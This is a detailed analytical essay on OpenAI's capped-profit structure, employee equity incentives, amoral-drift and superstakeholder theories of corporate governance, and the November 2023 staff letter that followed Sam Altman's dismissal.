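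These figures are averages, and an employee with most of their wealth in one company may accept a lower average to avoid losing everything. Employees may therefore favour the safe plan more than the table implies, with or without a cap.

### What the nonprofit stands to gain

The nonprofit gets nothing under the safe plan, because the company never becomes worth more than $500 billion. Under the gamble, it has a 50% chance of getting $700 billion, for an expected value of $350 billion. Capped holders expect $250 billion from the gamble, so the combined expected value is $600 billion, the same amount equity holders would expect without a cap. The cap therefore shifts the financial reward for gambling from equity holders to the nonprofit.

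A capped holder's payout has the same form as that of lenders to a company with a lot of debt, a case Jensen and Meckling (1976) considered. The lenders are owed a fixed sum, and they receive all of it if the company ends up worth more than the debt, or whatever there is if it is worth less. The owners keep everything above the debt, so in effect they hold an option to buy the company from the lenders for the amount of the debt. An option becomes more valuable when the possible outcomes are further apart, because its owner gains from the very good outcomes and loses no more in a terrible one than in a bad one.

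Jensen and Meckling showed that owners in this position can gain from a risky project even if it lowers the company's total value, and the nonprofit could too. If the gamble had only a 30 percent chance of success, the company would be worth $360 billion on average, less than under the safe plan. The nonprofit's expected share would still be $210 billion, compared with nothing under the safe plan.

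Jensen and Meckling argue that lenders who expect owners to act against their interests pay less for their claims or insist on contract terms that restrict what the owners can do. OpenAI's capped equity holders instead accepted contracts that put the nonprofit's mission ahead of their returns.

The nonprofit's board also controlled OpenAI, so the party with the most to gain financially from a gamble could decide whether to take it. The board didn't have to maximize the nonprofit's returns, and its duty to the mission might have been a strong reason to reject a dangerous plan. But choosing safety would have meant giving up potential gains for the nonprofit. A board that hoped to spend the surplus on enormous public benefits might even have considered the gamble the charitable choice.

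Since the 2025 exchange, the nonprofit has held ordinary shares, initially 26 percent of the company. A stake of that size would be worth $104 billion under the safe plan and an average of $156 billion under the gamble, so the nonprofit would now benefit from the safe plan too. It also has a warrant, a right to further shares, that pays only in an extreme outcome, as its old claim did. OpenAI says the warrant will bring the nonprofit significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

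### Financial risk and danger to other people

A plan that is safe for everyone else can still be risky for a company's finances. Weiss gives the example of a start-up worth $100 million, with two equal owners who can each veto safety decisions. The managers propose a safety feature that is good for society. It has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. On average the company gains $5 million.

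An owner with no cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. If the other owner's payout is capped at $50 million, they have already reached the cap. They gain nothing if the feature succeeds and lose $5 million if it fails, an expected loss of $2.5 million. They will veto the feature unless they care enough about society to accept that loss. The cap makes this owner more cautious about financial risk and therefore less willing to pay for safety.

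With a limit of $5 million, the same owner receives $5 million whatever happens, so even a slight concern for other people is enough to win their support, which is what OpenAI hoped the cap would do. A first-round investor with a binding point of $100 billion would have been in a similar position once OpenAI was worth $500 billion. The board could have given up $300 billion of the company's value for safety without costing that investor anything. A cap is therefore most useful when the company is worth far more than the binding point. Near that point, it can make holders resist anything uncertain, including safety measures, and far below it, they behave like ordinary shareholders.

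Profit caps do not make holders pay for harm to people with no connection to the company. Suppose the $1,200 billion gamble also does $1,000 billion of damage to such people if it fails. Including the damage, the gamble is worth $100 billion on average, far less than the safe plan. A holder with a cap of 10 chooses the safe plan, but would do so even without the damage.

If the chance of success rises to 90 percent and the damage from failure to $10 trillion, the gamble is worth only $80 billion on average after accounting for the damage. But the capped holder expects $450 billion from it, and so prefers it to the safe plan's $400 billion. The payout formula doesn't include the damage, so the holder's financial interest is the same whether failure means bankruptcy or catastrophe.

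A court could make the company pay for the harm it causes, which would lower *V* and give holders a reason to care about that harm. But shareholders and limited partners normally can't lose more than their stake, and Jensen and Meckling note that this limited liability only shifts risk to somebody else. When the damage exceeds the company's value, the victims bear the rest.

Capping profits may do more good if all competitors do it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits and then compete to build AI that would transform the economy. Larger promises make the competition safer, because a company that expects to benefit from a rival's donations has less to lose if the rival wins, and so less reason to cut corners. The effect fails when companies regard the donations as almost as bad as a disaster. OpenAI capped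 its returns while rivals such as Anthropic did not, so OpenAI's staff had no similar promise to reduce their losses if a rival won.

### Selling before the final day

The formula gives what the company eventually pays out, but OpenAI's staff got their money by selling units to investors. A unit's price can rise for years while its payout stays far below the cap. Suppose OpenAI grants a unit at $10 with a cap of 10 times that price, so the unit can pay at most $100. If buyers think it has a 20 percent chance of paying the full $100 and will otherwise pay nothing, they will offer about $20 for it. A successful new model might raise the chance to 40 percent and the price to $40. The employee's unit would then have doubled in value despite the strict cap, so the employee has as much reason to want the new model as any shareholder would.

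The cap matters even less if it starts afresh when a unit changes hands, which is one explanation for the high prices of OpenAI's units. Suppose staff can sell after the company chooses between the safe plan and the gamble and announces its choice, but before anyone knows the result. New buyers with a fresh cap of 10 would value the company at $400 billion under the safe plan and $600 billion under the gamble, because their cap would bind only at $6,000 billion. An employee who sells everything therefore does better if the company gambles, and leaves the buyers with the risk. Even if the cap also limited sale proceeds, the employee would be selling at $500 billion rather than $400 billion.

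Most people can't sell all their equity. If an employee sells a fraction *f* and keeps the rest until the end, the gamble is worth 600*f* + 250(1 − *f*), which is more than 400 when *f* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Anyone who can sell more than that has a financial reason to prefer the gamble, despite the cap.

Asplund estimates that an engineer with two years at OpenAI had roughly $8 million of units available to sell at the $86 billion valuation. The engineer could have sold all of them under the $10 million limit per person that OpenAI used before October 2025. A senior colleague with $50 million could have sold only a fifth, and in this example would still prefer the safe plan. OpenAI then raised the limit to $30 million, which would let the colleague sell three-fifths and lead them to prefer the gamble. Limits on sales may do more than a profit cap to keep senior staff interested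 in the company's eventual outcome.

Frequent tender offers also bring forward the date that staff care about. Microsoft might have waited about a decade to receive its full share of profits, while OpenAI's staff had five organised sales between early 2023 and August 2026, roughly one every eleven months. Victor and Woo report in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that the process leading to the first sale began the previous autumn, alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft. Augment argues in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that such sales are now better understood as a form of pay than as a one-time chance to cash out. If staff see them that way, they will closely watch whatever sets the price at the next sale.

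Employees often learn of a model's faults before investors do, so the chance to sell early can distort their judgement. Someone who expects trouble in two years and a tender offer in two months gains by keeping quiet until the sale is over. This would matter little if buyers knew everything the staff knew, because the price would already reflect the danger. A holder who has reached a cap has a further reason to sell, since keeping the units can only bring losses.

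Resale is one of several ways to profit from a company without reaching a cap. Large technology companies often invest in start-ups to get early access to technology or to create demand for their own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 percent put financial returns ahead of aims like these. Microsoft could therefore want OpenAI to move faster even if its own payout had reached the cap. Employees have a similar, smaller opportunity, because someone known for building a successful product can ask for uncapped higher pay at the next job.

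### One employee and the whole staff

All of this assumes that the holder can affect what the company does, and most employees can't do so alone. The average annual grant at OpenAI was $1.5 million in 2025, or three millionths of a company worth $500 billion. An employee who made OpenAI $1 million more valuable would add $3 to the value of that grant, or $12 to the value of four such grants.

Employee equity has a free-rider problem because each person who works harder does all of the extra work but shares the gain with everyone else who holds equity. In a 2001 draft of their study of stock options, Oyer and Schaefer concluded that options provide only a trivial incentive to employees below the top executives in any firm with about ten or more workers, and OpenAI has roughly 4,000.

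NCEO's *New Research* (2016) reports that the economists Alex Bryson and Richard Freeman think studies of profit sharing and employee ownership now refute the free-rider objection. Even if they are right that shared ownership improves performance, the pressure to perform must come mainly from colleagues, because the employee's own gain is still $3.

Employees' financial incentives are different when they act together. Suppose a decision would raise OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or $50 billion. The same $1.5 million grant would then gain $150,000. If all 4,000 employees could secure that decision by demanding it, each would have a substantial financial reason to want the demand to succeed.

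Collective action has a free-rider problem too, because each employee could leave the demand to the others. If one more signature raises the chance of success by one in 4,000, signing is worth $37.50 to someone with an average grant. That is little money, but signing takes a minute, while adding $1 million to the company's value might take months. Employees who threaten to resign also don't have to leave if the threat works.

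Shared equity probably influences employees more through what colleagues say to each other than through each person's own financial calculation. When nearly everyone would gain from the same decision, few people have a financial reason to argue against it, and a person with doubts hears mostly reassuring arguments. Refusing to sign may also damage friendships or standing at work. Employees who would never work a weekend for $3 could join a campaign worth $150,000 to each of them without thinking much about the money.

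A few people hold enough equity that their own decisions at work can matter to them financially. Brockman's stake is worth about $30 billion, so a 10 percent rise would add about $3 billion. As president, he also has far more influence over company decisions than an engineer with an average grant.

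## The argument that equity-holding staff can overpower a mission-driven board

Some legal scholars argue that staff with equity can push a company like OpenAI towards profit, even though OpenAI's staff had no vote and its board was free to ignore their financial interests. Their argument grew out of a theory that shareholders in ordinary public companies may hand control to someone who will cause harm, even though most of them would have voted against that harm.

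### Why a shareholder who cares about harm still sells

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) call this process amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In their example, a company can make $100 million by operating cleanly, or $150 million by operating dirtily and doing $60 million of damage to people who own no shares. After subtracting the damage, the dirty plan is worth $10 million less to society than the clean one.

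In the model, shareholders give the damage a weight between 0 and 1, but only when they feel responsible for it. For example, a shareholder who owns 0.1 percent of the company and gives the damage a weight of 0.9 has a $100,000 share of the clean profit or a $150,000 share of the dirty profit. If she feels responsible, she counts her share of the damage as a $54,000 loss, so the dirty plan is worth $96,000 to her. If the company holds a vote, she votes for the clean plan, because her vote matters only if it decides the result, and in that case she would be responsible.

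Then a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a valuation of $120 million. He plans to run the company dirtily, and he announces that if he gains control, he will buy out the remaining shareholders at a valuation of $110 million. If the bid succeeds, our shareholder gets $120,000 by selling and $110,000 by refusing. If it fails, the bidder still pays her $120,000, and she can buy the same number of shares back for $100,000. She makes more money by selling in both cases. The $54,000 of damage matters to her choice only if her own sale decides the outcome, so if the chance of that is one in a thousand, it counts for only $54. She therefore sells, as does everyone else who reasons the same way.

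Nobody can profit by doing the reverse. Someone who bought the dirty company to clean it up would pay $150 million for a business that would then be worth $100 million.

The theory assumes that people care about harm mainly when they feel responsible for it. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which between 10 and 25 percent of households didn't answer the door after a warning that the visitor might be a fund-raiser, which suggests that many people avoid situations that call for generosity. A shareholder with stricter principles, who acts only as she could want everyone to act, would refuse the bid because the extra $20,000 is less than the $54,000 of harm.

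Hart and Zingales also think takeovers are less dangerous than they used to be. American law now makes it hard to punish shareholders who hold out, and "poison pills", defences against hostile bids, in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. They expect some drift to continue because they think many directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price.

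### From shareholders to staff

OpenAI's investors couldn't sell control of the company to a bidder, because the nonprofit held it. Law professor Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) was the first article to apply amoral drift to AI companies. According to Matteo Gatti's review in the online law journal Jotwell, Tallarita saw that Microsoft could get much the same result as a takeover by hiring Altman and his colleagues. Hiring them would be like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's founding documents bind the company but don't stop its employees from taking their knowledge to an employer with no such limits.

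Tallarita doubted that better drafting would solve the problem, because a company that banned the pursuit of profit with no loopholes would struggle to compete for funding with rivals that left the question vague. He concluded that corporate governance might help for a while, but that only governments could deal with a catastrophic risk.

The logic of the takeover bid applies fairly well to staff. An engineer who leaves for a less careful company can tell himself that one engineer makes no difference. But unlike a shareholder who has sold, he will be doing the work himself, so he may find it harder to feel that someone else is responsible for the consequences.

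The theory is harder to apply when staff campaign together. Signing a petition is like selling a share if each person thinks their own name changes nothing, but like voting if they think they are deciding the company's future. People who thought of it as a vote would give more weight to the mission, so a secret ballot of OpenAI's staff might have produced a different result from an open letter.

### The superstakeholder argument

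In 2025 the Harvard Law Review published *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that turns these ideas into a general argument about AI companies. It introduces the word superstakeholder for an employee or supplier who is essential to a company and also holds a large claim on its profits. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Equity gives staff and key suppliers an interest in profit, and an appetite for risk like that of shareholders.
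2. They provide scarce labour and computing power, and they can take these away.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders, but not from staff and suppliers.
4. The pressure towards profit therefore comes from superstakeholders, and nothing in either company's structure counterbalances it.

On this account, AI companies create superstakeholders because they have little choice. Skilled people and computing power are scarce and expensive, and a young company has little to offer except a share of future profits. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

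The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board reinstated Altman. But the chapter offers no direct evidence of what motivated the staff, and says it "can only speculate" about why the board lost. The episode shows that the argument could be true of OpenAI, but not that equity was the cause, because staff without equity might have done the same.

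### Does equity change what staff want?

The first premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose a plan has an even chance of tripling a company's value or destroying it. An employee who has only a $300,000 salary, and would need six months to find another job, would lose $75,000 on average. If she also had $2 million of uncapped equity, she would gain $1 million on it on average. The chapter draws the same contrast between salaried staff, who want a stable employer, and staff with equity, who will accept more risk for the chance of a large gain.

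Elsewhere, though, the chapter says AI developers need not fear layoffs, because other companies are eager to hire them. Such an engineer would lose almost nothing if her employer failed, even if she were paid only a salary. Equity would give her a reason to like the gamble, but without it she would have no financial reason to oppose it. Paying AI engineers in cash might therefore remove an incentive to take risks without adding an incentive to be safe.

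The chapter also has to show that employees' financial interest in profit motivated them. It states that researchers have widely studied equity's power to turn employees into "profit-focused capitalists", and it cites one article on pensions and shareholder primacy and another on employee ownership plans and shareholder wealth. But studies of employee equity have mostly measured performance rather than choices between money and a mission. To show what was at stake, the chapter says the value of OpenAI employees' equity rose nearly 300 percent between two sales, but the valuations it gives, $29 billion and $80 billion, make the rise about 176 percent. That is still a huge gain and shows how strong the temptation was, but it doesn't show how many employees gave in to it.

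Hart and Zingales don't need this step. The shareholders in their model care about harm throughout but still sell, because no single sale changes the outcome. Similarly, hundreds of employees who believed in the mission might each go along with a campaign that weakened it, because no one person's refusal would stop the campaign. This version is harder to refute than the chapter's, because it would still hold given good evidence that OpenAI's staff were idealists.

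Staff may also resist a board for reasons that have little to do with profit. Hart and Zingales mention that a shareholder who works for a company may prefer high wages to high profits. They add that managers and workers may care a great deal about the company's survival, and that this could persuade shareholders to accept a dirty technology if the company could not survive without it. In November 2023 the board's decision put OpenAI's survival at risk. By the chapter's reasoning, salaried employees who wanted a stable employer would also have had cause to oppose it.

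A profit cap should weaken the first premise, but the chapter treats OpenAI's cap as too high to matter, calculating that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. That multiple applied only to first-round investors, and Microsoft's limit of $92 billion in profit could have taken effect much sooner. The premise is stronger for staff, because they could sell their units long before reaching the cap.

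### Where the leverage comes from

PPUs carried no vote, so the staff's power over the board came from being hard to replace. An engineer paid entirely in cash would have had the same power. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes the staff's action as "informal unionization", a description that would fit just as well if none of them had owned equity.

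Equity can even make employees' threats to leave less believable, because they lose any unvested equity when they go. Suppose an engineer has $4 million of unvested equity, and a rival offers her a package worth $2 million more than her current pay excluding that equity. Leaving would cost her $2 million, so she will probably tolerate many board decisions she dislikes.

If the board then makes a decision that cuts the value of her equity to $1 million, she would gain $1 million by leaving, but $3 million if the board changed its mind and the old value returned. Her best course is to threaten to leave and hope the threat works. Equity can therefore keep staff at a company for years, then stop doing so when the board most needs them to stay. According to the chapter, outside investors considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero after Altman's dismissal, which would have put many employees in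 this position.

The chapter is right that equity can matter in a confrontation, but the second premise depends mostly on scarcity. If the engineer were easy to replace, the board could let her go and hire someone else. A hard-to-replace engineer with no equity could still threaten to leave, though she might do it over something other than the company's value.

Microsoft's power over OpenAI also need not have depended on its stake, since a cloud company without one could have had great power too, depending on the contract between them. Microsoft's interest in the outcome went beyond its stake, since its own share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal.

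People and firms that aren't superstakeholders can also have leverage over a board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026) cites examples from Weiss's work on how AI start-ups are structured. Venture capital funds often invest in stages, and they can use the prospect of the next payment to push a start-up to give safety a lower priority. Large technology companies can use their influence over a start-up to pursue their own aims. A founder whom the company depends on can block a focus on safety that he dislikes. The founder's power doesn't depend on equity, and Altman, who said he had none, is an obvious candidate for it.

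On Weiss's account, the board is weak because it depends on people who may not share its priorities. Their priorities might differ because they hold equity, but also because of ambition, a rival product or a sincere disagreement about safety.

Scholars also disagree about which group defeated OpenAI's board. Lecture slides by the law professor Gadinis (2026) describe the nonprofit board as keeping formal control "until investors overwhelm it" and do not mention staff. The two groups' contributions are hard to separate. The staff's threat to leave was believable partly because Microsoft had promised them jobs, and that promise would have achieved little if the staff had refused to go.

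### Staff who have other offers

The strong job market, which the chapter treats as a source of power for staff, also makes them less dependent on any one company's equity. If a rival will match an engineer's pay, including future grants, she has less reason to care whether her current employer thrives.

A rival's job offer matters less to an employee with a lot of vested equity she hasn't been able to sell, because even if she leaves and keeps the equity, it will lose value if her old employer does badly. Suppose one employee has $5 million of vested units and another joined last month with none. Both could find equally good jobs tomorrow, but only the first would lose much if OpenAI's value collapsed. The superstakeholder argument therefore fits long-serving staff with large unsold holdings much better than recent recruits. If equity drove staff to resist the board, the long-serving holders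 should have resisted harder, after allowing for differences in seniority and loyalty to colleagues.

Staff who want more caution can also leave. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a safety researcher whom several companies want to hire can threaten to resign over a reckless release. Being able to leave gives staff more influence, whatever they want, so it pushes a company towards profit only if the people it most needs to keep want profit more than safety.

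Some staff may simply want to see their work built. Fried and Reiter point out that a board thinking of shelving a powerful system has to consider that its engineers might take the project to another company or start their own. These engineers would be a serious obstacle to the board, but not because of their equity, which might well lose value if a rival version succeeded.

### What the boards were protected from

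The third premise is only partly right about OpenAI. OpenAI's 2019 rules for putting the mission before financial returns applied to employees as well as investors. OpenAI thus treated its staff's financial interests as a possible danger to the mission, a risk the chapter suggests it overlooked. But the rules covered only decisions inside the company and couldn't stop anyone from resigning.

According to Fried and Reiter, as of April 2026 the holders of Anthropic's common stock, typically founders and employees, elected two of its seven directors. The trust elected four, and investors with preferred stock elected one. Anthropic's staff could therefore have some influence over the board by voting, as well as by threatening to leave.

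The chapter suggests another weakness in OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit's directors had no shareholders to answer to and little contact with daily work, so they may have failed to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react. This is plausible for the outside directors, but it explains the decision as a whole less well, because the directors who dismissed Altman included Sutskever, the chief scientist, who worked with the staff every day.

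### Boards that do too much

Fried and Reiter are mainly concerned with the directors rather than the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors, but let people the investors didn't choose, whom Fried and Reiter call self-appointed mission guardians, decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that guardians will do too little for the mission when founders, investors and staff press them for profit, and they cite the superstakeholder chapter as one version of it. But they argue that guardians may also do too much for the mission, harming investors and defeating the mission itself.

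Their leading example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an eleven-seat board, with nine seats for independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors looked after the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years.

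In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, after its independent directors had decided that selling the ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's values. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, several lawsuits followed, and Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. In 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, including the sales the directors had wanted to end.

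Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Its board came close to wiping out the investors and failed to remove Altman. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

The evidence for this argument is thin in places. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time its shares fell, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from the dispute. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. At OpenAI, the departures may have made other companies safer, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors might have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety. They generalise from only two failures, one of which came after two decades in which the arrangement worked tolerably well.

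Unilever used its formal powers over Ben & Jerry's to get around the directors. OpenAI's investors had no such powers, yet its board lost despite having full legal control of the company. The superstakeholder chapter can explain the OpenAI board's defeat because it considers the people a company can't do without, as well as legal rights.

According to both papers, OpenAI's board acted within its powers, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board then gave way. The papers differ on what needed protecting. The chapter focuses on the mission, which staff and suppliers could profit from abandoning. Fried and Reiter put more weight on the investors, whose money the directors could sacrifice without answering to them. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had been accountable to people with money at risk. They are probably right, but such directors might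 have avoided a crisis by never putting the mission first, which is the danger the chapter describes.

Hart and Zingales had already pointed out that when a board chooses its own members, nobody can remove ineffective managers. They thought this problem mattered less in charities, where most decisions are about how to share out money, than in businesses that have to compete. OpenAI's board oversaw both a charity and a competitive business, so its members needed commitment to the mission and the commercial judgement to foresee what staff and Microsoft would do.

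Fried and Reiter's argument depends on the chapter's second premise more than they acknowledge. The attempt to dismiss Altman endangered OpenAI's investors because the staff could leave together. If the board could have easily replaced the staff, the dismissal might have stood and the investors would have faced much less risk. The more a company depends on its staff, the more dangerous it is for a board to act against their wishes, whether or not they own equity.

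OpenAI's later directors could learn from the events of 2023, and Fried and Reiter don't expect them to repeat those events in the near future, partly because engineers could take abandoned projects elsewhere. They think the directors may instead be tempted to put profit or growth before the mission, which would be amoral drift. This could happen without another revolt, because directors who expected staff to resist a plan could drop it before anyone outside the boardroom heard of it.

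## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and late on Tuesday OpenAI announced his return. The superstakeholder argument relies heavily on this episode, in which employees with valuable equity prevailed over a board that had full legal control of the company. The employees did have money at stake, but three signers have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about why they wanted Altman back, and none of them gave money as the reason.

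### From dismissal to return

The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had been waiting for a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying consistently and setting executives against each other. Most of his supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

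*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes McCauley's deposition, in which she confirmed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three of them concerned safety reviews. Altman had told the board that reviewers had approved three changes to GPT-4, when they had approved only one. He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a review. He had claimed that OpenAI's legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review. The other incidents were his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release, his slowness in adding a safety expert to the board, and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. Some of this evidence was second-hand. Sutskever admitted that he knew about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute only from Murati and had not checked it with anyone else.

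Staff heard almost none of this at the time. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as a director. He resigned within hours, as did research head Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, but GeekWire, citing court filings, reports that Microsoft executives heard the news only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

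On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

By then, OpenAI's executives had turned against the board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, they gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit if they did neither. Sutskever recalled the executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner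 replied that it would be consistent with the mission.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, its interim chief executive of two days, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would be joining Microsoft. The Information (2023) published that news at 12:17 on Monday morning, Pacific time, and first reported the staff letter at 6:49, so the staff already had Microsoft as an alternative employer when they threatened to leave.

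In the letter, staff told the directors they were unable to work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 500 people had signed by Monday morning. By Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 had signed, or 94 percent, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who was one of the directors the letter asked to resign.

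Altman spent Tuesday negotiating over a new board and asking Microsoft's executives what they thought of the candidates. Nadella objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon. He later testified that OpenAI could have ignored his views, and Microsoft had no formal power over the nonprofit's board. The parties settled on Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to remain from the board that had dismissed Altman. Altman returned as chief executive, initially without a board seat, and agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct.

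### The money at stake

The dismissal came during a tender offer. The Information reported that a group of investors led by Thrive Capital was about to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more, from employees and other holders at a valuation of $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected it only at a lower price. Shontell (2023) wrote on Monday in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the buyers had not yet sent the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

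If current staff had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. The units they expected to keep were worth far more on paper. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, put the holdings of key employees at more than $10 million each. An employee could lose both a large payment due within weeks and most of the value of the units she might have hoped to sell in later years.

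Investors had even more reason to worry. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital, Thrive and other venture firms held claims on OpenAI's profits, which most of them had bought that April in a $300 million tender offer at a valuation of $29 billion, but they had no control over the company. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that some were considering suing the board because their investments might become worthless. No one had yet lost the money when there was talk of valuing the stakes at zero. That figure was a judgement about what OpenAI would be worth if Altman and the staff left.

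Press reports from that week describe the tender as at risk, but they don't name any investor who formally withdrew. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, had committed about $100 million before the dismissal, and The Information could not confirm afterwards whether it still planned to take part. The sale then went ahead at the original $86 billion valuation. HRKatha (2023) reported that OpenAI gave staff an extra month, until January 5, 2024, to decide whether to sell.

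Shontell also reported an understanding that one of the venture firms had helped draft the staff letter, but named neither the firm nor a source. If this is true, investors helped organise what looked like a revolt by employees. Later that day, in the same magazine, Mathews covered the venture firms' efforts to bring Altman back and described the letter without mentioning any investor involvement in it. The claim is plausible, since the firms badly wanted the letter to succeed, but a single unsourced remark is weak evidence. Even if a firm helped with the wording, hundreds of employees still had to decide whether to sign.

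### What Microsoft's offer did to the financial motive

Microsoft was prepared to compensate OpenAI's staff for what they would lose by leaving. Nadella testified in May 2026 that hiring Altman's team and matching their pay and equity could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar (2026). He had already confirmed the figure in a deposition.

The estimate seems to have started with OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. During the crisis he texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the units that Sutskever had already vested. Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* quotes The Information's account of the texts and points out that $29 billion was also OpenAI's valuation in the earlier share sale. This is probably a coincidence, because at that valuation staff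 would have owned the entire company, leaving nothing for Microsoft or the venture firms. At the $86 billion valuation in the pending sale, they would have owned about a third, a much more believable share. Lightcap was therefore probably pricing the units at or near what staff expected to get before the board dismissed Altman.

Suppose an employee has units worth $8 million at the tender price and expects them to be worth $1 million if Altman stays away. Without an offer from Microsoft, Altman's return is worth $7 million to her. If she thinks there is an even chance that Microsoft will match her equity in full, she can expect $4.5 million without him, so his return is worth $3.5 million to her. If she is certain that Microsoft will match it, she gains nothing financially from his return.

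A matched offer therefore weakens the staff's financial reason for wanting Altman back. It also makes their threat to leave more believable, because they would lose less by leaving, so the offer could have helped them get him reinstated.

When most people signed on Monday, they knew that Microsoft had jobs for them. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay only on Tuesday, the day after Lightcap's texts. Some staff may have heard privately that a match was coming, but many must have signed while their equity still looked to be in danger. A financial motive is easier to believe for those signers than for anyone who signed after reading Scott's promise.

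A match at the tender price would also have been worth more to some employees than to others. An employee who expected OpenAI to be worth several times $86 billion within a few years would have valued $8 million of its units above $8 million of Microsoft shares. OpenAI's equity had tended to attract people who expected this, and they turned out to be right. A more cautious colleague might have preferred Microsoft shares, which are easier to sell.

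The venture firms had no such protection. If the staff moved to Microsoft, OpenAI would lose the people who gave it its value, and the firms would keep claims on whatever remained. Both groups had stood to lose from Altman's dismissal, but after Microsoft's offer, an outside investor who wanted only to protect their money would have had a stronger reason to bring him back than an employee with the same aim and a firm promise from Microsoft.

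### Six reasons to sign

Employees might have signed for any of several reasons, and each would leave different evidence behind.

| Reason | What one would expect if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Equity | People with larger stakes sign sooner, and interest fades once Microsoft guarantees their pay |
| Loyalty to Altman | People resign before they have another job, and those who distrust him refuse to sign |
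| The board's silence | Staff ask for reasons, and a convincing explanation would calm them |
| Pressure from colleagues and bosses | Later signers follow earlier ones, and a secret ballot would produce less support |
| Fear for the company | People who distrust Altman sign anyway |
| Fear for the mission | Staff who care most about safety sign, and think the alternatives are worse for it |

Some employees were clearly loyal to Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to express their loyalty and say they would resign. Pachocki and the other researchers who resigned on Friday left before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. They put their unvested units at risk, although they could reasonably expect Altman to start a new venture and want them to join. Their resignations are better evidence of loyalty than signatures on Monday's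 letter, because nearly everyone was signing by then and signers did not yet have to leave.

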